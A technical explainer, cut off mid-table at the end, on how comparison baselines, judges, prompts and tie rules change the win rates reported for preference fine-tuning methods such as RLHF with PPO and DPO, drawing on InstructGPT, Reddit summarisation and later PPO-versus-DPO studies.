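# How the choice of comparison baseline shapes reported gains from preference fine-tuning

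## What a win rate measures and what it is measured against

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from judgments about which of two responses is better. Chatbot developers use it to make their models more helpful, safer or more pleasant. They usually report its benefit as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to one from another source, called the comparison baseline. The baseline may be a person, the same model before preference fine-tuning or a rival company's product, and the choice can change the size or sign of the reported gain.

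### From pretraining to preferences

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model writes fluently, but it continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, includes an example chosen to show this. When asked for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, produced three more requests for stories.

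The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses written by people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts. Good examples are expensive, though. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

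Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version of preference fine-tuning that OpenAI used. Labellers rank several responses to the same prompt, between four and nine in the InstructGPT work. A second network, the reward model, learns from these rankings to score any response, with preferred responses scoring higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher scores.

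This is still the textbook pipeline, but practice has changed in some ways. Production teams repeat the loop with fresh comparisons, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip preference tuning entirely where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Such a program can't assess tone, style or general helpfulness, so Liu and colleagues treat preference tuning and automatic checking as complements.

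### The training objective, and how PPO and DPO pursue it

Most preference fine-tuning aims, directly or indirectly, at one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward model's score and π the model in training, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model that π has to stay close to, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far π is from π_ref. It is the average, over responses that π produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability π gives a response and the probability π_ref gives it, so it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Without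 that penalty, training could push the model toward responses unlike anything the labellers compared, where the reward model's scores mean little and text that nobody likes can score highly.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) works on this objective by trial and error. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used on a language model, the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for divergence from the reference policy. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. PPO makes choices that did better than expected more likely and those that did worse less likely, but it limits each update. Once a choice has become, say, 20% more or less likely than before the update, moving further in the same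 direction brings no further gain. On seven robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method got 0.82 with the 20% limit and −0.39 with neither a limit nor a KL penalty. PPO has many settings like this one, so a researcher can easily run it badly.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) dispenses with both the separate reward model and the trial and error. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this gives the reward as β times the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt.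 What remains is a loss that needs only the preference pairs, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. DPO training raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, both relative to the reference policy, with the largest updates on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. In theory PPO and DPO share an optimum, so a measured difference between them comes from the data, the optimisation or the settings.

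The choice of reference policy affects the trained model, while the choice of comparison baseline affects only the reported win rate. The two are easy to confuse, and sometimes the same model serves as both. Ouyang and colleagues penalised their largest model for drifting from its SFT version, then reported its win rate against that version. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the reference policy was a small open model, Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on preferred responses, and the comparison baseline was a set of stored responses from the dataset.

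"Baseline" also has an unrelated meaning in policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, where the algorithm subtracts a baseline, given by the value function, from the reward to make its updates less noisy. Rafailov and colleagues use the word in this sense when they write that their reward function "does not require any baselines". The same paper compares DPO with many baselines in the ordinary sense.

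### What goes into a win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define the win rate of a model π against a comparison baseline b as an average over three things:

$$\mathrm{WinRate}(\pi, b) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim b(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(\text{judge prefers } y \text{ to } y' \mid x)\big]$$

In practice, an evaluator samples prompts, gets a response to each from the model and the baseline, and counts how often the judge prefers the model's response. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the judge's preferences and how often each prompt and response occurs. Their result allows any increasing function to be applied to the preference probability first, and different functions stretch different parts of the scale. The evaluator still has to choose the baseline,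 the prompts and the judge, because the proof does not determine them.

The choice of prompts alone can change a win rate substantially. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its developers sorted the prompts by topic, took 30 from each of several topics, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare a GPT-4 model's answers with those of Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 53.3% of the time on film recommendations and 96.7% on programming games in Python.

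The judge decides which response is better, and may be a person, a reward model or, very often now, another language model. Judges disagree by amounts that many papers would report as a result. In a check on 160 Arena battles, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate over Llama-2-13b was 78.8% with GPT-4 as judge, 81.2% by the users' votes, and 86.9% and 89.4% according to two graduate students who checked the facts. The students also disagreed about which opponent was harder to beat, since one gave GPT-4-Turbo a higher win rate against Llama-2-13b than against GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other gave it a lower one. The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO, DPO lost under a simple GPT-4 prompt, with a 47% win rate, but won 54% of the time under a prompt that also asked about conciseness and 58% with human judges.

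Ties are common. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that 20.4% of about 1.37 million Arena comparisons up to September 2024 were ties. Papers handle ties in incompatible ways, so a model that wins on 40 of 100 prompts, loses on 30 and ties on 30 can have different win rates in different papers.

- Half credit for each tie gives 55%. This is the rule in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), where the judge sees each pair in both orders and a verdict that flips with the order counts as a tie.
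- No credit for either side gives 40%, which looks like a defeat. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on research tasks, uses this convention.
- *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) throws out pairs on which the judge's verdict flips with the order. If all 30 undecided cases are of that kind, the answer is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If the judge consistently called them ties, they stay in the denominator and the answer is 40%.
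- Wins minus losses, divided by the number of prompts, plus one, gives 1.10 on a scale where 1 means parity. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) reports this as a "win score".

Counting each tie as half a win is the most sensible default, because the two sides' win rates then add up to 100% and a 50% result always means they are even. However, a stricter test for a clear win produces more ties, which under this rule tends to move every result closer to 50%.

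### The kinds of comparison baseline

Evaluators draw on seven main sources of opposing responses, and a win over each settles something different.

- **Human-written text.** Does the model write better than the person who did the same task? That depends on who the person was and how hard they tried.
- **The dataset's "chosen" response.** Preference datasets store pairs with a label for the better one, and an evaluator can pit a new model against the stored winners. This can look like a human standard without being one. In the Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, a language model of unknown identity wrote both responses, and people only picked between them.
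- **The SFT checkpoint.** What did the preference stage add to imitation? This comes closest to isolating the effect of preference fine-tuning, provided the SFT model had decent training of its own.
- **A prompted base model.** How much of the improvement was available for the price of a good prompt? Ouyang and colleagues took some care here: two of them spent an hour each looking for the best text to put in front of the user's request, and the reward model picked the winner.
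- **Best-of-n.** Here one draws n responses from a model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Does training achieve more than simply searching with the same reward model? The search costs n responses per query, so it can be a strong opponent and still an impractical product.
- **A rival method.** Is DPO better than PPO, or some newer method better than DPO? The answer is worth little under tuning asymmetry, when one method got more search over its settings than the other.
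- **A fixed anchor.** How do many models rank against each other? A benchmark's organisers pick one model, often a commercial one, and compare every entrant with it. A high score is then no evidence about how much any particular stage of training helped.

Win rates for a single trained model can vary widely with the baseline, as they did for InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, to GPT-3 with the carefully chosen prompt 71 ± 4% of the time, and to the SFT model 73.4 ± 2% of the time. A reader who saw only the first figure would considerably overestimate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues sensibly used the SFT model as the baseline for their main charts because its performance was "near the middle of the pack".

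### Why the same improvement looks different against different opponents

The standard way to relate win rates to one another is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every competitor a single score s and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(s_A - s_B)\big)}$$

The gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores is the log-odds of a win, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Reward models use the same formula, applied to responses instead of whole models, and so does the derivation of DPO. Elo ratings are the same scores in different units. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Chatbot Arena first published Elo ratings and later switched to fitting Bradley–Terry scores directly. A simple average of each model's win rates is unsuitable for such a ranking because,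 as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, it gives a win over a weak opponent the same weight as a win over a strong one.

Suppose preference fine-tuning improves a model by 0.5 units of log-odds, or about 87 Elo points, and the model is compared with three opponents: one as strong as the model was before training, one 3 units weaker and one 3 units stronger. The changes below are calculated from unrounded figures.

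| Opponent | Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain in points | Change in number of wins | Change in number of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 | +24% | −24% |
| 3 units weaker | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 | +2% | −38% |
| 3 units stronger | 4.7% | 7.6% | 2.8 | +60% | −3% |

The model improved by the same amount in every row. In percentage points, the gain looks substantial against the equal opponent and negligible against the weak one. As a relative increase in wins, it looks largest against the strong opponent, where the model wins 60% more often but still loses more than nine times in ten. One could report just as accurately that losses to the weak opponent fell by more than a third. The odds of winning rise by a factor of 1.65 in all three rows, which is a reason to compare log-odds when two papers use opponents of different strength.

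An opponent of similar strength also makes a real gain easier to detect. If each measurement uses 500 prompts and the before and after measurements are treated as independent, the gain in the first row is nearly four standard errors. The gain is about one and a half standard errors against the weak opponent and just under two against the strong one, so even a careful researcher could miss a real improvement.

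Giving each model a single score assumes that preferences are transitive, so that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Such scores cannot represent cycles, which language-model judges sometimes produce. The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than transitivity. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry then requires A to beat C about 77.8% of the time, but real judges may prefer A at a different rate.

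The InstructGPT results allow a rough check. Ouyang and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, public collections of language tasks. These won 29.8% and 26.8% of the time against the SFT baseline, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. From these figures, Bradley–Terry predicts that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time and the T0 model about 88%. In direct comparisons it won 78% and 79%, each give or take 4 points. The predicted order of the models was right, but the predicted win rates were about nine points too high. This may be because the gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt, as in the Arena's film and programming questions, whereas simple Bradley–Terry assumes a single gap. Converting a win rate against one opponent into a win rate against another therefore gives a reasonable rough estimate, but it can't replace a direct comparison.

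## Reddit summaries: human-written references and the supervised model as opponents

Eighteen months before InstructGPT, several of the same OpenAI researchers applied preference fine-tuning to a much narrower task, summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models first on examples and then on comparisons, and reported how often people preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. Many later papers adopted the method, the task and this measure. "Better than the human reference" is a weaker claim than it sounds, although the references were still useful for comparing one model with another.

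### The 2020 experiment

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a one- or two-sentence summary. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million such posts down to 123,169, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, or about 18 to 36 words, to reduce the influence of length on the results.

The SFT models learned to imitate these summaries. Hired labellers then compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on the labellers' choices and ran PPO against it, with the SFT model as the reference policy. In the final evaluation, labellers chose between each model's summary and the Reddit author's own.

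The RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters won roughly 70%.

Part of this advantage came from length, because the RLHF models had learned to write near the top of the allowed range, where they could cover more of the post. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labeller's choice from which two writers were being compared and the logarithm of the ratio of their summaries' lengths. Setting that log-ratio to zero gives an estimated win rate for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered the RLHF models' win rates by about five points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B RLHF model and the 6.7B supervised model, which is the better measure of what preference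 fine-tuning added.

### How good were the references?

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the top overall score to 23% of the Reddit authors' summaries, 20% of the 6.7B supervised model's and 45% of the 6.7B RLHF model's. The supervised model's summaries were about as good as the human ones it imitated, but neither set was often excellent.

One of the paper's examples helps explain why. A 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first real date, at the beach, and mentions that he once had a girlfriend for three years but they never went on a date. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." Someone who read only the summary would probably think he was returning to dating.

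The Reddit authors wrote their summaries for people who had the whole post in front of them, but the labellers judged how well a summary served a reader who could not see the post. When the labellers compared summaries for the training data, they wrote down what they took each one to mean before reading the post, and a summary that relies on context does badly in that exercise. The RLHF model also learned from tens of thousands of these labellers' choices, whereas the Reddit authors never saw the instructions. The model's 61% win rate therefore shows that it met the labellers' standard better than people who hadn't been given that standard.

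The researchers filtered the references after noticing that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. Their reward model later scored the discarded summaries as clearly worse on average than the ones they kept, so win rates against unfiltered Reddit summaries would probably have been even higher. Even so, one referee remarked in the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* that such reference summaries "are usually noisy". Another referee wanted more comparisons with outside systems, particularly Google's summarisation model PEGASUS.

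References for news articles were worse. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their models on CNN/DM, a standard set of CNN and Daily Mail articles in which the "human summary" is a list of highlights from the website. Labellers gave these highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the article's first three sentences 6.23, or 5.68 after an adjustment for length. A program that copies three sentences therefore beats the human reference on CNN/DM. The researchers suspected a mistake and checked 143 of the comparisons, including 20 in which the labeller had strongly preferred the copied sentences. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the headline had already made it, and ten contained information that was not in the article. Copying did poorly on the Reddit posts, which is largely why the researchers chose them as their main task.

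Later work supports this low opinion of the stock references:

- *References Matter* (2025) scored the CNN/DM highlights against ten summaries per article that crowd workers had written to clear guidelines. On measures of word overlap, the highlights did worse than every model's output in all cases but one.
- *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) looked at XSUM, another news collection, and a common word-overlap score. When computed against the dataset's own references, the score correlated negatively with human ratings of faithfulness. The correlation became much more positive with references by freelance writers.
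- In *Curriculum-Guided Abstractive Summarization* (2023), human judges rated a purely supervised summariser above human-written TL;DRs for overall quality, even though its summaries were shorter on average. Preference fine-tuning is evidently not necessary for beating this kind of reference.

Human summaries are harder for models to beat when the writers set out to write good ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) collected new human summaries for five datasets and compared them with the output of five language models. On every dataset, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness was larger with the new summaries than with the original references. The paper attributes this to contamination, meaning the models may have seen the published references in training. I would not rule out the simpler explanation that people writing under controlled conditions do better work than whoever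 produced the originals.

The Reddit summaries are still a useful comparison baseline. They are the same for every model, and they were close in strength to the models of 2020, which makes win rates more sensitive to differences between those models. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the small RLHF model's 61% win rate against the summaries and the large supervised model's 43% imply that the small model would beat the large one about 67% of the time. This is a substantial difference, and it doesn't depend on the references being good.

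Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that their supervised models were not a fair opponent. Those models learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the RLHF models also learned from thousands of hours of careful judgments by paid labellers. A fair test, they wrote, would have spent a similar amount of labeller time on high-quality demonstrations and trained a supervised model on those, but they could not afford it. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of learning from comparisons from the benefit of better data.

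### InstructGPT's choice of opponents

Ouyang and colleagues removed part of this problem in 2022. They paid screened contractors to write demonstrations, so their SFT model imitated people who knew the instructions. Their main baseline was the 175-billion-parameter SFT model instead of human text, and InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate is measured against that model.

That figure, for the largest InstructGPT model, comes close to isolating the effect of preference fine-tuning. The 1.3B and 6B versions were compared with the same 175B opponent, so their win rates also reflect their much smaller size and understate how much preference fine-tuning improved them.

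The SFT model was also well trained. Its loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after one pass through the data, which is when training would normally stop. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because they found that the extra passes improved both reward-model scores and human ratings, and they chose the final version by reward-model score. Stopping after one pass would have given them a weaker baseline and a larger reported gain.

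They were similarly careful with GPT-3. Most of their test prompts came from customers who were using early InstructGPT models and therefore wrote plain instructions, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So they repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

The InstructGPT comparisons did not include a baseline with equal resources. Training the 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the RLHF stage took 60. Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to 33,000. A win over the SFT model shows that the extra stage helped, but not how much spending the same money on more demonstrations would have helped. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) offer some evidence from other language tasks in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. In their experiments,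 reinforcement learning with a learned reward did better than supervised training on five times as much data, and a combination of the two did best. They could not run the comparison on InstructGPT because OpenAI had not released its data.

### The open reproduction

The Reddit data was public, so outsiders could rebuild that experiment. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did so in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they trained the SFT, reward and PPO models with four random seeds, all at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. They used GPT-3.5 to judge the resulting summaries against the Reddit posters' own, with each pair in random order. They adapted the judging prompt from one by Rafailov and colleagues, and the criteria were accuracy, coverage and coherence.

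Win rates rose with model size, as they had in 2020. Huang and colleagues plotted all the win rates and gave numbers for the extremes. Those numbers are shown here beside two measures of the reward models.

| Model size | Reward model's accuracy on human choices | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | PPO model against the Reddit authors' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% | under 20% in two over-optimised runs |
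| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% | better than OpenAI's released 1.3B model |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% | nearly 80% for the best model; also better than OpenAI's 1.3B |

The two bad runs at 1B earned higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but they had drifted very far from the reference policy and produced whole sentences without spaces. One reason may be that the 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance, as the second measure in the table shows, so optimising harder against it could easily lead away from what the judge preferred. A researcher who ran a single seed at this size might have ended up with a working PPO model or a broken one. If that model served as the baseline for a new method, the method's reported gain would depend on the seed.

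Length again affected the win rates. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models and won more often, but they still did better when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. The researchers also tried optional reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, but at equal lengths the models with and without it performed about the same. A reader who saw only the overall win rates would have concluded that whitening makes summaries worse.

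The "nearly 80%" does not show progress over the 70% from 2020, because the judge, the instructions and the models all differed. The reproduction's single learning rate makes the experiment easy to repeat, but it does not suit every stage equally well. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates for their supervised models and chose ones about 21 times higher (for the 1.3B model) and 9 times higher (for the 6.7B) than the rate in the reproduction. Their PPO learning rates were only about five times and twice as high. The shared rate may therefore have left the SFT models further from their best than the PPO models, which would exaggerate the gain from PPO. This is only a suspicion, since different model families need different settings.

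### Small errors that weaken a baseline

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details. Several concern mistakes that produce no error message and leave a model that seems to work.

Models train on batches of texts, and shorter texts need filler tokens to bring them up to a common length. The training loss ignores this filler. Many programmers use the end-of-text token as filler for convenience, so the loss also ignores the real end marker and the model never learns to stop. Its summaries then run on until they hit the length limit. If the SFT baseline has this bug, PPO may teach the model to stop, and the fix will raise the win rate attributed to preference fine-tuning.

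Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It is common in supervised training, and InstructGPT's SFT stage used it. Leaving it on during PPO causes errors because PPO compares each token's probability before and after an update. On the first pass, before any update, the ratio should be exactly 1, but with dropout on, the same model gives different probabilities each time. PPO then responds to changes that never happened, and its estimate of the KL penalty also becomes unreliable. Methods without such ratios, like DPO, are much less affected. This difference matters because new methods so often claim to beat PPO, as DPO did on this same Reddit task.

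The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token. Its scores at other positions are close to arbitrary, and Huang and colleagues found that they were almost always negative. If a summary reaches the length limit before it ends, code that reads the score at the last position gives PPO a meaningless reward. Huang and colleagues instead give every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1, as they believe OpenAI also did. This keeps the rewards meaningful and encourages the model to finish within the limit.

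Stiennon and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they trained their supervised Reddit models with 16-bit numbers and their RLHF models with more precise 32-bit ones, and forgot to correct for this before the human evaluation. They estimate that the lower precision hurt the supervised models less than a 20% increase in size would have helped them. The mismatch favoured RLHF, but its effect was small compared with the effects they report.

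### The Reddit task since 2025

All these models are tiny by current standards, and their win rates are of historical interest. Researchers still use the task to test new training methods because it takes little compute and its summaries are short. Some papers follow the original setup closely. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) starts from a 2.8B Pythia model fine-tuned with SFT on the Reddit data, and has GPT-4 compare its output with the Reddit author's summary. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a language model to label preferences, with a prompt that repeats the 2020 definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage nearly word for word.

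Papers no longer share a standard comparison baseline, however. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the SFT model, which a 13B model trained with DPO on human labels beat 55.7% of the time. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) uses the preferred response from the dataset, which was often written by a model. Models wrote both summaries in more than half of the training pairs, according to the counts that Stiennon and colleagues give.

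*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports win rates of 48.5% for an SFT model, 57.3% for PPO and 68.1% for its own method. Its results table labels the opponent "ref", which most naturally means the human reference, but the text describes a comparison between the initial and the trained models. The SFT model's score doesn't show which opponent was used, because it would probably be near 50% against either.

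Length limits have also drifted. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* allows 50 tokens per summary, close to the original limit. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows 128, although its judge prompt describes a good summary as "both precise and concise". Because length affected the earlier results so much, win rates under such different limits are hard to compare.

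*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) is unusual in comparing the same model with several opponents. With ChatGPT judging overall quality, its LLaMA-based summariser won 43.4% of the time against the SFT model, 39.2% against an RLHF model and 74.6% against MPO, a rival method that also generates its preference labels automatically. The paper's method aims at factual accuracy more than overall quality, so the two losses do not count heavily against it, but a comparison with MPO alone would not have shown them.

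## DPO against PPO: a rival method that was first weak and then tuned

DPO's reputation rests largely on a comparison with PPO. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, it outperformed PPO in their experiments. In 2024, two other teams ran PPO more carefully and found that it outperformed DPO, slightly on chat and by a wide margin on programming.

PPO and DPO usually both start from an SFT model, so these results can be checked by comparing each trained model with the SFT model it started from. If a PPO model does worse than its SFT model, the run has failed, and a win over it is poor evidence against PPO as a method. Several published baselines fail this check, including some DPO models.

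### The 2023 experiments on film reviews and summaries

The most controlled of the 2023 tests used film reviews. GPT-2-large, a small language model, was trained to continue the first two to eight tokens of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure directly how well each method optimized the objective that PPO and DPO share. For training data, they had an SFT model write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, then used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs from each set of four.

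A method can often earn more reward just by drifting further from the reference policy, so the researchers trained each one at several strengths of constraint. They used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO, and target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO. The sweep had 22 runs, including some that used two simpler methods. The researchers plotted average reward against KL after every 100 training steps, and DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL.

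The researchers gave PPO a fair amount of help. They ran an off-the-shelf implementation and their own version, which had normalised rewards, batches of 1,024 samples and further tuning. They also trained PPO on the classifier's true scores, and DPO still did better. The true scores give PPO all the information it needs to reach the best possible trade-off, so its shortfall must come from the optimisation. The experiment is good evidence that PPO is hard to run well, even on a small problem, but weaker evidence about what a better PPO run could achieve.

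For summarisation, every method started from the same public SFT model, a version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J trained on Reddit posts. The researchers tried sampling temperatures from 0 to 1 and compared each method at its best setting. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Both figures are for a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most probable next token.

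*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO's β was not meaningfully tuned, although it used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 elsewhere. Its appendix lists DPO's settings for summarisation but not PPO's, so it is hard to know how much work went into tuning PPO.

In a small study, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, compared three sets of summaries with those of the PPO model at temperature 0.

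| Summaries compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgments | Human win rate | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1.0 | 199 | 17% | 12% |

DPO's 58% is between two and three standard errors above 50%, depending on how one treats pairs that two people judged. The PPO model beat the SFT model it started from, which won 43% of the time, but that margin is only about one and a half standard errors.

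In the last row, the PPO model's output at temperature 1.0 won only 17% of the time against its own output at temperature 0. In log-odds, this drop is about five times DPO's lead over PPO. The researchers deserve credit for looking for PPO's best temperature, because sampling PPO at 1.0 would have made DPO appear to win by a much larger margin.

DPO's lead was larger on text that neither model had trained on. On news articles from CNN/DM, DPO beat the dataset's highlights 36% of the time, and PPO beat them 26% of the time.

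### A dialogue test without a working PPO model

The third experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data and did not produce a useful comparison with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a 6-billion-parameter PPO model, which its developers had trained on the same data, rather than training their own. They could not find a prompt or temperature at which it did better than the untuned Pythia-2.8B, a base model less than half its size.

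The DPO paper reported this openly and used best-of-128 instead, sampling from a model fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses. It called best-of-128 "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance", citing its summarisation results and noting that best-of-128 and PPO optimise the same reward function. DPO matched or beat best-of-128, and was the only method that improved on the dataset's preferred responses without drawing many samples per prompt.

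Best-of-128 is a fairly strong baseline. It uses the reward model without any reinforcement learning, so it avoids the risk of an unstable training run, and the researchers found no further gain from drawing more samples. However, it can only select from responses that its starting model already generates fairly often. PPO can move further from that model, which can improve or worsen the responses. The dialogue experiment shows that DPO could match a compute-intensive search, but how it would compare with a good PPO model on dialogue remained an open question.

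### Three changes to PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, took up that question. They were puzzled that academic benchmarks favoured DPO while the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. They began with an open-source PPO implementation, DeepSpeed-Chat, at a batch size of 64, and made three changes:

- **Advantage normalisation.** The advantage is how much better a choice turned out than the value function expected. Rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard spread stops the size of the updates from depending on the scale of the reward.
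- **Large batches.** Each round of training used 512 responses instead of 64, which makes the updates less noisy.
- **A moving-average reference model.** The reference policy is no longer frozen. It slowly follows the model in training, so the KL penalty discourages sudden moves more than a large total distance.

The researchers tested these changes on Anthropic's dialogue data with Llama-2-7B, and on two collections of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests, with CodeLlama-34B. They scored dialogue with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project that was not used in training. For programming, the score is the share of problems the model solved within 5 attempts on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContests. In the table, each row after the first PPO row adds one change to the row above it.

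| | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

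On the introductory APPS problems, unmodified PPO solved fewer than half as many as the SFT model, but PPO with all three changes scored 5.8 points higher than SFT. A team that tested only unmodified PPO would have concluded that reinforcement learning damages a programming model.

In Xu and colleagues' results, advantage normalisation brought the largest improvement at all three APPS levels, including 20 of the 26 points gained on introductory problems. This makes sense given the reward, which was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The researchers instead credit large batches with the greatest benefit, but they added the changes in only one order, so the table doesn't show how much large batches would have helped alone.

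In the dialogue column, by contrast, unmodified PPO already beat DPO, scoring 0.706 to DPO's 0.611. The three changes raised PPO to 0.718, so they account for only about a ninth of its final lead. On this task, a working PPO run was enough to reverse the impression left by the 2023 paper, even without the changes.

### One pair of models, three opponents

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare dialogue responses on 100 prompts. It compared responses from the same PPO and DPO models with the dataset's preferred responses, with the SFT model's responses and with each other. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The last column counts each tie as half a win.

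| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss | Win rate with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against the dataset's preferred responses | 57 | 21 | 22 | 67.5% |
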